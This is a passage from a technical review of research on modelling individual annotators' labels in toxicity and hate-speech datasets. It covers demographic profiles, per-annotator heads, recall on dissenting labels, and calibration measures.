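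No published comparison isolates the offset, but two results suggest that it accounts for most of these gains. The first is on the MultiDomain Agreement dataset, where AART, whose annotator vectors probably act only as offsets, scored 77.4 on individual labels. Sarumi and colleagues' model scored 77.7 with an identity token that passes through the whole encoder and can interact with every word. The two studies used different encoders and data splits, which could mask a difference of a few points in either direction, but there is no sign that the interaction added much.

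The other result is from the toxicity data, where Deng and colleagues' annotation embedding gained 4.9 of the 5.5 points. The embedding contains only how often a person used each label, so it approximates an offset, but more loosely, since the encoder can combine those frequencies with the words of the comment.

Despite both results, annotators may still differ in their views about content. With 30 or 60 labels per person, a threshold is much easier to estimate than an opinion about religious jokes, so the interaction may exist but be too weak for these models to learn. The Gab Hate Corpus is well suited to testing for it because each of its 18 annotators provided thousands of labels, and the token's gain of 8.0 points there is among the largest. Calculating AUC separately for each annotator would show whether any of that gain comes from something besides differences in strictness.

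## Does knowing an annotator's demographics help?

A per-annotator head or an annotator embedding has to learn about each person from that person's labels. Demographics might provide a shortcut. If people over 60 tend to object to a certain kind of joke, a model could learn this from all of them and apply it to one who has labelled very little. In the formula for annotator embeddings, the annotator's own offset and vector would give way to those of the annotator's group g:

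sᵢⱼ = tᵢ + b_g + u_g · vᵢ.

Everyone in the group then gets the same prediction for a comment, so the shortcut works only to the extent that group members judge comments alike.

### Two ways to add demographics

One way to use demographics is to learn separate parameters for each group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) inserts a group layer between the encoder and the per-annotator heads. For example, a comment's vector passes through the layer for women before it reaches the head for a female annotator. Each group layer has 590,592 parameters, and each head has 1,538. A lighter model, from *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026), learns a vector for each attribute value, averages the vectors that apply to an annotator, and combines the result with the text.

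The other way is to describe the annotator in words and put the description before the comment. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) does this in a few sentences, describing the reader, for example, as a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. A group layer starts with no information about what "woman" or "aged 55 to 64" means, while a pretrained encoder already has many associations with these words from its training text, and some of them will be stereotypes.

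### A large gain from profiles and survey answers

Fleisig and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. The annotators in that dataset had reported their demographics and answered survey questions about the kinds of sites they use, their experience of toxic comments, the effect of technology on people's lives, and whether toxic comments are a problem. The model predicts each annotator's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The baseline takes only the text as input and is trained to predict each comment's average rating. The table gives mean absolute errors.

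| Input besides the comment | Individual ratings | Average rating per comment | Variance of a comment's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Identifier | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and identifier | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

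Adding annotators' demographics and survey answers to the text reduces the error in predicting individual ratings by 22% and the error in predicting the variance among annotators by 33%. The 33% reduction is relative to a weak baseline. The text-only model predicts the same rating for everyone, so its predicted variance is always zero, and its error of 1.16 is presumably the average variance in the data. A baseline that always guessed a typical variance would be harder to beat.

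The survey answers alone do as well as the demographics alone. Fleisig and colleagues also tested single items. The most useful was the opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, with an error of 0.87 on individual ratings, followed by race with 0.88. Neither is a real improvement on the text-only model. Gender, education and political leaning each gave an error of about 1.0, or 0.12 worse than the text-only model. Adding a sentence about gender removes no information from the comment, so this increase must come from how the models were trained. It is larger than the 0.09 reduction in error from using all the demographics. A model with three items (race, the opinion on toxic comments, and social media use) still reached 0.79, the same as with all the demographics.

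The best model may also have learned to identify individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues had no annotator identifiers, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers, and fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator. They split the data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both the training and test sets. The model could therefore use a full profile to learn how strict one person is. Such a specific profile also protects an annotator's privacy little better than an identifier does.

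One objection to this reading is that the actual identifiers made predictions worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this is because a pretrained language model uses words better than arbitrary codes. They point out that jury learning, on the same ratings, had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with identities as well, so the identities held information that their own model failed to use. The three-item profile is better evidence for shared patterns, because an average of 31 annotators share each combination of answers. But one of the items is the annotator's opinion on toxic comments, which is close to a measure of how strict they are.

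### No gain from group layers

Orlikowski and colleagues tested group layers on 5,002 annotators from the same toxicity data, with about 22 labels each, after reducing the ratings to toxic or not toxic. Their baseline already had a head for every annotator. A third model assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes, to measure the effect of the extra parameters without demographic information. The table gives macro F1 on individual labels for some of the groups.

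| Group | Annotators | Heads only | With group layers | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Doctoral degree | 51 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

None of the differences is significant. Over all the groups, the model with random assignments most often had the highest average.

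The design limits what a group layer could add. Both the layer and the head are linear, so if nothing nonlinear lies between them, they combine into one linear step:

Wⱼ(G_g h + c_g) + bⱼ = (WⱼG_g)h + (Wⱼc_g + bⱼ).

Here G_g and c_g are the weights and constants of the group layer. An ordinary head could have learned the combined weights without this layer, so the layer can help only by pooling the labels of a group's members. With about 17 training labels per annotator, pooling should have been valuable if the members judged similarly.

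Orlikowski and colleagues relate the result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not be.

The two studies used the same ratings, but their results don't contradict each other because they made different comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether adding an annotator's profile improves on the text alone, while the group-layer experiment tested whether adding demographics improves a model that has already learned from the annotator's own labels. The group-layer experiment also tested only one attribute at a time, so combinations might do better.

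### Profile or name?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in one experiment, using combinations of attributes. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on five tasks, including the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and the safety ratings in DICES-350. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with an identifying number for the annotator, or with both. They trained each version 30 times to average out chance differences.

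When the annotators also appeared in the training data, adding their four demographic attributes raised macro F1 on all five tasks. Adding each annotator's ID number raised it much more, and adding the attributes to the ID number made no substantial difference. For annotators absent from the training data, the attributes brought almost no gain over text alone.

To find out what the model had learned from the attributes, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. In the offensiveness data, one common profile was white women aged 50 to 59 with a college degree, which 17 of the 262 annotators shared. The gains were largest for unique profiles, which identify individual annotators, and common profiles showed no consistent gain. Another possible explanation, which the researchers raise but don't test, is that people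 with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more.

Cai and Zafarani's results also leave open whether written annotator profiles help by conveying demographics or by identifying individual annotators. The profiles improved the AUC of two small fine-tuned language models by 0.5 and 0.6 points on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where both the test comments and their annotators were new to the model. The gains were 2.4 and 7.5 points on POPQUORN, where only the comments were new. Cai and Zafarani attribute the larger gains to POPQUORN's many contested comments and its small training set of 1,050 comments, which weakens a text-only model. But the gains would also be larger on POPQUORN if the models used the profiles to recognize annotators they had seen in training.

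### How much of a label can a group explain?

Wang and colleagues measured the group shift, the part of a judgement that people with the same background share. They calculated how much of the variation among labels of the same comment each demographic attribute explains. The most any single attribute explained was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

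When an attribute explains 6.2% of the variation, groups can differ by enough for a survey to detect easily. Suppose annotators belong to two groups of equal size, and half of all annotators find a comment harmful. The attribute explains 6.2% of the variation if about 62% of one group and 38% of the other find the comment harmful. At 1.7%, the shares would be about 57% and 43%.

A difference between demographic groups in how often they find a comment harmful changes a yes-or-no prediction only when the groups' rates fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 26% of one group and 14% of another find a comment harmful, the best guess for a member of either group is "not harmful". A model can therefore estimate the group difference exactly and still predict the same labels as a model that has no information about annotators.

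This fits the results of Cai and Zafarani, whose model adds a demographic correction r to the scores of a text-only classifier:

final scores = text scores + αr.

The weight α is close to 0 when the text-only classifier is confident and grows with its uncertainty. The corrections helped most on comments that annotators disagreed on and on those where the text-only classifier was uncertain, and could hurt on unanimous ones. Cai and Zafarani split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus at random 1,400 times. With three labels, the gain from demographics rose with disagreement in the test data (a correlation of 0.26). The correlation was only 0.01 after they removed the middle label, "unclear", which also eliminated most of the disagreement.

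### The aggregation argument

Wang and colleagues argue that tests on single labels hide the value of demographics. Let p be the share of a group that finds a comment harmful and p̂ the model's prediction of it. If ȳ is the average label of n members, the expected squared error is

E[(p̂ − ȳ)²] = (p̂ − p)² + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of one member's label around p. The first term is the model's error about the group. The second comes from the personal differences that demographics can't explain, and averaging over n people divides it by n.

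Suppose 40% of the whole pool find a comment harmful, but 50% of one group do. An annotator-blind model predicts 0.4 for this group, and a perfect demographic model predicts 0.5. A single label from this group has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Group members averaged | Error, annotator-blind | Error, demographic model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.250 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 17% |
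| 25 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 80% |

The demographic model is better by 0.01 in every row. Averaging removes the noise that made this improvement look small, without adding information about the group. The formula assumes the members' personal deviations are independent. If many members share a trait the profile omits, such as their politics, part of the noise remains however many people are averaged.

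### Does aggregation explain the measured gains?

Wang and colleagues tested the argument by training four language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. The models first estimate what share of a broad pool would find the text offensive, then predict the particular annotator's yes-or-no answer. One version gets only the text. Another also gets the annotator's profile and predicts whether the annotator's group is more or less likely to be offended than the pool. A third also generates reasoning about how that background bears on the text. The table shows averages over models and datasets, and the last three columns are mean squared errors.

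| Version | F1, individual labels | Share of a group | Share of the pool, from averaged answers | Share of the pool, stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.357 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| Profile | 0.355 | 0.179 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Profile and reasoning | 0.351 | 0.181 | 0.075 | 0.037 |

Profiles didn't help on individual labels. Nine models that were prompted but not trained gained slightly, from 0.410 to at most 0.426. The trained models' error for the whole pool fell from 0.120 to 0.075, a 38% reduction.

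The aggregation argument can't explain much of that reduction. Group shifts are deviations from the pool's average, so they cancel when all annotators are included. If an annotator-blind model already predicted exactly what share of the pool chose each label, adding demographics couldn't improve its pool-level predictions.

The yes-or-no format is a more likely cause. The trained models always output the most probable next word, so a version given only the text gives the same answer for every annotator. If 40% of the pool find a comment offensive and the model answers "no" each time, its average is 0 and its squared error is 0.16. A model whose answers vary with the profile can produce an average between 0 and 1. Answering "yes" for 20% of the annotators would reduce the squared error to 0.04, even if none of them found the comment offensive.

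A comparison with BERT supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on individual labels without information about the annotators. Averaging its yes-or-no predictions gave an error of 0.120 in estimating the share of the annotator pool who would object, but the probability behind those predictions had an error of only 0.029. Adding demographics hardly changed that smaller error, which was 0.030 with a written profile and 0.028 with learned embeddings. A site that wants to know what share of people would object to a comment can use this probability without asking its annotators for their age or race.

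The shares the language models state directly did improve with profiles, from 0.045 to 0.037. Wang and colleagues find that models without a profile overestimate agreement. Across the trained and prompted models, the versions without profiles put the share below 10% for 37.1% of comments, compared with about 26% for those with profiles and 16.8% in the data. But the profile versions have an advantage unrelated to demographics, because their 0.037 comes from averaging estimates over many different profiles, and averaging cancels errors. Their single estimates improved only from 0.050 to 0.047.

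Shares within a group are the natural test of the aggregation argument because the shift doesn't cancel there. The error in the predicted shares fell by about a tenth, from 0.198 to 0.179, and their correlation with the true shares rose from 0.291 to 0.303. The yes-or-no format also affects these errors. After Wang and colleagues converted the shares into one label per group, F1 was 0.375 for all three versions.

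The models did pick up some differences in how groups react. In one example, a Canadian annotator rated a text that insulted Canadians. The text-only version predicted that 10% of the pool would be offended, while the version that reasoned about the profile predicted 40%, close to the actual 43%. That version also correctly predicted that this annotator would be offended, but its reasoning included the claim that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence. Overall, the untrained models that reasoned about profiles were less than 4 percentage points better than chance at recognising which groups react unusually to a particular text, and no other version was significantly better than chance.

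### Which conflicts remain?

Kumar and colleagues and Pei and Jurgens found that groups of annotators differ on average, but adding group layers to classifiers didn't improve predictions of individual labels. These findings can both be true if group differences account for only a few percent of the variation in labels. Averaging over hundreds of people in a survey can reveal a difference that small, even if it does little to help a classifier predict one person's label.

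Fleisig and colleagues also scored individual ratings, so the scoring method doesn't explain why they gained so much. They gained more partly because they compared profiles with text alone, included opinions in the profiles, and tested on annotators the model could recognise. We don't know how much each of these contributed, or why annotator identifiers hurt their model but helped Llama 3 much more than demographics did.

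The form in which a model receives demographics can also matter. Wang and colleagues' BERT model improved from 0.192 to 0.312 in F1 on individual labels when given a written profile, but only to 0.197 with learned demographic embeddings. DEM-MoE, which had done best in most of Xu and colleagues' tests, had a balanced accuracy of 0.505 in the same study, barely better than guessing.

Demographic profiles might improve a model's predictions because they describe annotators, or only because they identify them. A simple control could separate these explanations by giving every annotator someone else's profile and keeping it the same in training and testing. The model could still use the profiles to tell annotators apart, but the profiles would no longer describe them, so any remaining gain could not come from demographics.

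## Do models trained on individual labels still reproduce the majority?

Accuracy can't show whether a model does more than repeat the majority, because a model that catches some dissents may score no higher than one that always predicts the majority label. Suppose an annotator dissents on 15 of 100 comments. A model that correctly predicts the majority label every time matches the annotator on 85 comments. A model that catches 5 of the 15 dissents but wrongly predicts a dissent on 5 other comments also matches the annotator on 85.

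| | Perfect copy of the majority | Model of the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 85 labels that match the majority | 85 | 80 |
| Correct on the 15 dissenting labels | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Recall on dissenting labels | 0% | 33% |

Recall on dissenting labels is the share of those labels that the model predicts correctly. It enters accuracy as follows:

accuracy = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d·r,

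where d is the share of the annotator's labels that dissent, r is the recall on them, and f is the share of the annotator's other labels that the model gets wrong. A model beats the perfect copy only if d·r is larger than (1 − d)·f. With d at 15% and r at one third, f has to be below 5.9%. On a yes-or-no task, this means that more than half of the dissents the model predicts have to be real.

Recall means little without f, because a model that always contradicted the majority would have a recall of 100%. It also needs a baseline, because models sometimes get the majority label wrong, and on a contested yes-or-no comment every such mistake matches the dissenting labels. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, a prompted language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) and two encoders trained on majority labels were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments. Each contested comment has exactly one dissenting label, so these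 models had a recall of 30–45% without any information about the annotators.

Comparing predictions for two annotators who gave the same comment opposite yes-or-no labels avoids the problem. An annotator-blind model predicts the same label for both, so it is always right about exactly one of them. A multi-annotator model can also be right about both or wrong about both, and these two outcomes are equally likely if its predictions differ between annotators only at random. If it is right about both more often than it is wrong about both, it has learned something about who dissents, though that may be only which annotators are strict.

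Indirect evidence suggests that some models would pass this test. Sarumi and colleagues' identity token improved predictions of individual labels on HS-Brexit but not of majority labels, so the gain probably came from comments where the model predicted different labels for different annotators.

### Measures that come close

Researchers rarely report recall on dissenting labels. Davani and colleagues scored their model's annotator heads on all individual labels together, so a head that always predicted the majority label could still have contributed to a high F1. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) argues that the field needs metrics that reflect minority views, but doesn't propose one.

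The broadest evidence comes from *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), which compares annotators instead of labels. It tested 15 algorithms, including per-annotator heads, on 46 datasets, several of them about hate or abuse. Each annotator received a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who chose a different label for the same text. Prediction error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.033. Error here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the squared range of the scale. For a model that answers only yes or no, the increase would be 2.5 more wrong labels in every 100.

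We would expect this if the models lean towards the majority, but it could also happen because careless annotators disagree with others and are hard for any model to predict. The test also made it easier to follow the majority than it would be in deployment. Every test text had at least one label in the training data, so a model could learn how other annotators had judged it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, check whether a model's predictions disagree as much as the annotators do. For each pair of annotators, they compute Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 at chance level. Doing this for the real labels gives a matrix M, and doing it for the predicted labels gives a matrix M′. Their measure is

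DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖,

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect model has a DIC of 0. An annotator-blind model predicts complete agreement between every pair, so if ten annotators actually have a kappa of 0.4 with one another, its DIC is 1.15.

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on images and video. On street scenes that ten people rated for safety, two models had nearly the same accuracy (0.47 and 0.46) but different DIC scores (0.36 and 0.29). DIC can therefore detect when a model's heads all agree, which accuracy can miss, but it can't detect whether the heads disagree on the same items as the annotators. For example, the heads in Bazaid and Zubiaga's models disagreed on 21–33% of comments, close to the annotators' rate, but these could be different comments from the ones the annotators disagreed on.

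Some annotators' dissents may be easier to learn than others'. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies how people label the logical links between sentences, not harm. Its annotator-embedding model reproduced some annotators' habit of choosing a particular label when the majority chose another. But it predicted "no relation" too rarely for two annotators who overused that label, which is surprising because overusing one label should be a simple habit to learn.

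### The HateXplain experiment

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether soft labels or per-annotator heads help on contested posts. They trained three BERT-base classifiers to label HateXplain posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on soft labels. The third had a head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it output the label with the highest average probability across the heads. Of the 950 contested posts in the test set, 405 were "boundary" posts, which every annotator labelled either "hateful" or "offensive".

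| | Majority labels | Soft labels | 106 heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, boundary posts | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with majority label "hateful" | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with majority label "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
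| Share of contested posts where the output matches the dissenting label | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Mean confidence on errors, boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three models did much worse on contested posts, and the heads had the largest gap. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover what the majority vote discards, and that the fix has to come earlier, for example by having annotators use a graded scale of harm.

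The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it never scores a head on its own annotator's labels. Suppose 70 heads correctly predict that their annotators would call a post offensive, and 36 correctly predict that theirs would call it hateful. The averaged output is "offensive", as it would be if the heads voted, so the 36 correct predictions of dissent are lost before scoring. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can have this effect and name jury learning, which lets an operator choose whose predictions count, as a stronger alternative.

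Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the majority label, so correctly predicting a dissenting label would count as an error. The drop from 0.579 to 0.545 means the averaged heads are worse at predicting the majority label of three particular annotators on contested posts, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the heads learned their annotators' views.

The match with dissenting labels is no better as a test. A model that predicted the majority label perfectly would score zero, so the majority-label model's 0.291 comes from errors in predicting the majority. The heads score only slightly higher, at 0.307. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the models' outputs on contested posts as about 70% aligned with the majority, but accuracy on those posts is only 55–58%. The difference of 12–15 percentage points must be labels that none of the post's annotators chose.

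The heads' lower accuracy on contested posts comes entirely from those with the majority label "offensive". On contested posts with the majority label "normal", the published figures imply that accuracy rose from about 0.57 with the majority-label model to 0.71 with the heads. "Offensive" is the rarest of the three majority labels, at 28% of test posts, so a head trained on 50 posts with a typical mix of labels would have learned from only about 14 "offensive" ones. Heads with so little data may predict the more common labels instead.

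Averaging alone can also explain why the averaged heads are less confident. If half the heads give "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and "offensive" 0.1, and the other half do the reverse, every head is 90% confident but the average is 0.5 for each label. The highest average probability can never exceed the average of the heads' highest probabilities. Averaging heads that differ at random would lower confidence too, so the drop to 0.495 isn't evidence that the heads learned what people disagree about.

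Low confidence on errors is not the same as calibration, although Muhumuza and colleagues describe it that way. A model that was 49.5% confident about every post, including the easiest ones, would have the same confidence on its errors.

Muhumuza and colleagues report a test set of 1,892 posts, but their counts for the three majority labels (548, 594 and 782) add up to 1,924. Their overall accuracies are consistent with 1,924, which is also about a tenth of the corpus once posts without a majority label are removed. The smaller number is probably a mistake and doesn't change the comparison.

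### Higher confidence in dissenting labels

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about multi-annotator models. They used DisCo, a model that takes a text and an annotator's identifier as input. They trained it on MultiDomain Agreement, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which annotators judged whether a post was meant to offend. They defined confidence as the probability the model gives to an annotator's actual label, averaged over five passes through the training data.

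On all three datasets, DisCo was less confident in dissenting labels than in labels that matched the aggregated one. But it was more confident in the dissenting labels on texts where a second model, trained on aggregated labels, gave the aggregated label a probability below 0.5. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that DisCo learns from votes that aggregation discards.

But the way Anand and colleagues selected the texts could produce the reversal by itself. With two labels, if the majority label has a probability below 0.5, the dissenting label has one above 0.5. The wording of these texts therefore already suggests the dissenting label, and another model is likely to learn the same thing from it, with or without annotator identifiers. One example is a remark that something is still better than Nero's poetry, which the majority called offensive. Anand and colleagues judge the majority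 labels in their examples to be wrong. Correcting a mistaken majority is useful, but an annotator-blind model trained on individual labels might do so equally well.

Another of their results is closer to comparing two annotators on the same comment. For each contested text, they changed only the annotator and counted how many different labels DisCo gave a confidence above 0.5. On MultiDomain Agreement and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, only one label passed that threshold for more than half of the texts, though both did for a notable minority. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, only one label passed for over 75% of texts, and more than one passed for about 12%.

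DisCo thus predicts different labels for some annotators, but it often predicts the same label for all of them, even on labels it was trained on. It could do worse on new comments. But the averages understate how well it eventually fitted the training labels, because they include the first passes through the data, when the model had learned little.

### Why models fall back on the majority

Pooling is the easiest cause to identify. If the individual heads correctly predict dissenting labels that their average or vote misses, pooling is responsible, and using the heads' separate outputs fixes the problem without retraining.

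Each annotator's head can also have too few labels to learn how that annotator dissents. An annotator who dissents on 15% of 50 posts gives a head only seven or eight dissents to learn from. Anand and colleagues blame such a shortage for DisCo's results on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where annotators gave 17 labels on average. Belay and colleagues got better results with clusters of like-minded annotators than with individual ones, which also fits this explanation.

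On the other hand, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many texts an annotator had labelled and a model's error for that annotator. Both findings can be true. A model that predicts the majority label for an annotator with few labels will still be right most of the time, so its average error may barely reflect its failure to predict where that annotator disagrees with the majority.

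Rare positive labels make the shortage worse. Davani and colleagues found that in GoEmotions, on average, only 1.6% of an annotator's labels were positive for fear and 4.0% for joy. At a rate of 1.6%, an annotator with 100 labels has a 20% chance of having no positive ones. They report that some heads had no positive labels in training. Such a head can learn only to predict the negative label. In a harm dataset, it would miss every comment that its annotator alone found harmful, even if the annotator had labelled hundreds of harmless ones.

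The shared encoder can also lose information that a head needs, because training updates from other annotators' labels may outweigh those from the head's own. Vitsakis and colleagues suspected such a conflict when a model with separate annotator heads did badly on ArMIS, a dataset of Arabic tweets. Its F1 on majority labels was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for a model with a single output. ArMIS should have suited separate heads well, since every tweet was labelled by the same three people, who described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. During training, the total loss stayed fairly stable while the losses of individual heads fluctuated widely. Adding a hidden layer improved the results.

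However, the models may have trained too little. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, appears to be 10⁻⁸ in Vitsakis and colleagues' paper, 500 times smaller than the 5 × 10⁻⁶ Davani and colleagues used on GoEmotions. On HS-Brexit, both the heads and the single output scored below 0.5, and always answering "not hateful" would have scored far higher. A stronger test of the shared encoder would use the Gab Hate Corpus, where the most prolific annotators have enough labels to train separate classifiers. If those classifiers caught dissents that the heads missed, sharing the encoder would be the likely cause of the misses.

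A model with only per-annotator offsets will also miss the comments that a strict annotator accepts but the majority rejects, because a strict annotator's offset can only raise scores.

Finally, some dissents can't be predicted from the text and the annotator's identity. If 5 of the 15 dissents in the opening example are slips, a perfect model of the annotator's stable views has a recall of at most two thirds. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and these highlights offer some evidence that slips are not the main source of disagreement in that dataset. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both chose divided by the number either chose. On boundary posts, the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who gave different labels and 0.568 for pairs who gave the same one. People who disagreed had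 mostly noticed the same words, which suggests that they had not misread the post. But someone can highlight an obvious slur and still choose almost at random between "hateful" and "offensive".

Even without labeling slips, a model can have zero recall on an annotator's dissents and still describe that annotator correctly. Suppose the majority accepts a set of jokes, but one annotator objects to 30% of the religious ones, for reasons the text doesn't reveal, and to 5% of the rest. The best yes-or-no prediction for every joke is "harmless", so a perfect model would never predict a dissent. It would still give dissent a probability of 0.30 for religious jokes and 0.05 for the rest. Researchers can distinguish this model from one that only repeats the majority by checking whether it gives dissent a higher probability on the comments where the annotator did dissent.

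## Do soft labels and per-annotator models improve calibration?

The effect of soft labels and per-annotator models on calibration depends on whether the test compares a model's probabilities with majority labels or with the distribution of annotators' labels. No model can match both on contested comments.

### Four measures

Suppose three of five annotators rate the severity of a cyberbullying comment as "moderate" and two rate it as "severe". Two models both correctly predict the majority label, but model 2 assigns it a far higher probability than model 1 does.

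| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total variation | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' split | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.85 |

All three scores compare the model's probability pₖ for each label with the share qₖ of annotators who chose it, and lower is better. Total variation is ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|, the amount of probability that must move between labels to match the annotators' split. The Brier score is Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)². The log score is the soft cross-entropy used in training, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, which can't fall below 0.67 for this comment.

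When each comment has few votes, an overconfident model can score better on total variation than a calibrated one. If 90% of a large pool find a comment harmful, five annotators drawn from it will all call it harmful 59% of the time. Predicting 1 then gives the lowest expected total variation, while predicting the correct value, 0.9, gives the best expected Brier and log scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) needs many comments. It sorts them into bins by the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely label, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

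ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of comments in bin b and N the total. Suppose the test set holds 100 comments like the one above, and model 1 is 80% confident about each. It predicts the majority label every time, so against majority labels it is underconfident by 20 points. But it matches only 60% of the individual labels, so against the annotators it is overconfident by 20 points.

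### Majority or annotators?

ECE normally measures accuracy against the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object that this penalises a model whose predicted probabilities exactly match the share of annotators who chose each label. Such a model always ranks the majority label highest, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% on every item where annotators disagree. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to give the majority label a probability of 100% on every item, and its probabilities would no longer match the annotators' labels.

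On sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a perfect model, whose predictions match the annotators' vote shares exactly, had an ECE of 0.25 against majority labels. This was worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Because the perfect model always picks the majority label, its ECE is the average share of votes that went to other labels.

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by one fitted number, the temperature. For example, scores of 0 and 2 give a probability of 0.88, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.73. The most likely label stays the same. In the experiment by Baan and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ECE against the majority label from 0.14 to 0.03, but total variation distance from the annotators' split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The worst predictions improved, but fewer predictions matched the annotators'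 split almost exactly. On average, the model went from more certain than the annotators to less certain. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, so this was close to the best result possible with a single number fitted to majority labels.

The objection is to using the majority label as the reference, but ECE can be computed against other labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, draw labels at random from the annotators' votes and compute ECE against those. They also show that fitting a temperature to majority labels can worsen calibration against the annotators' votes. In one artificial dataset, annotators split 70–30 on one group of items and agreed on the rest. Temperature scaling reduced ECE against the majority from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised ECE against the annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label for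 the contested group was always the same, so fitting to it favored high confidence on those items.

Even with annotators as the reference, ECE is a weak test. If 30% of all labels in a dataset are "harmful", a model that gives every comment a probability of 0.3 has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish harmful comments from harmless ones. The Brier and log scores penalise this model because they compare predictions with votes comment by comment.

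*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead treats annotators' labels as noisy copies of one true label. If an annotator answers "yes" with probability a when the true answer is "no" and with probability b when it is "yes", the expected share of "yes" labels is a + (b − a)m, where m is the probability that the true answer is "yes". With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, only 90% of labels are expected to agree with a model that is correctly certain of the true answer. The formula assumes that, for a given true label, the annotator's error rate doesn't vary with the model's score. This is hard to accept for harmful comments, because people disagree most about borderline cases.

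### One model, two training targets

Bisharat and colleagues tested soft labels against post-hoc calibration on 9,553 Instagram comments, each with five labels. Their model, built on the encoder DeBERTa-v3-base, takes a comment and the five before it as input and makes two binary predictions, whether the comment is worse than mild and whether it is severe. They trained one version on majority labels and an otherwise identical version on the distribution of annotators' votes, excluding votes for "not cyberbullying". They tested both on comments from held-out Instagram posts.

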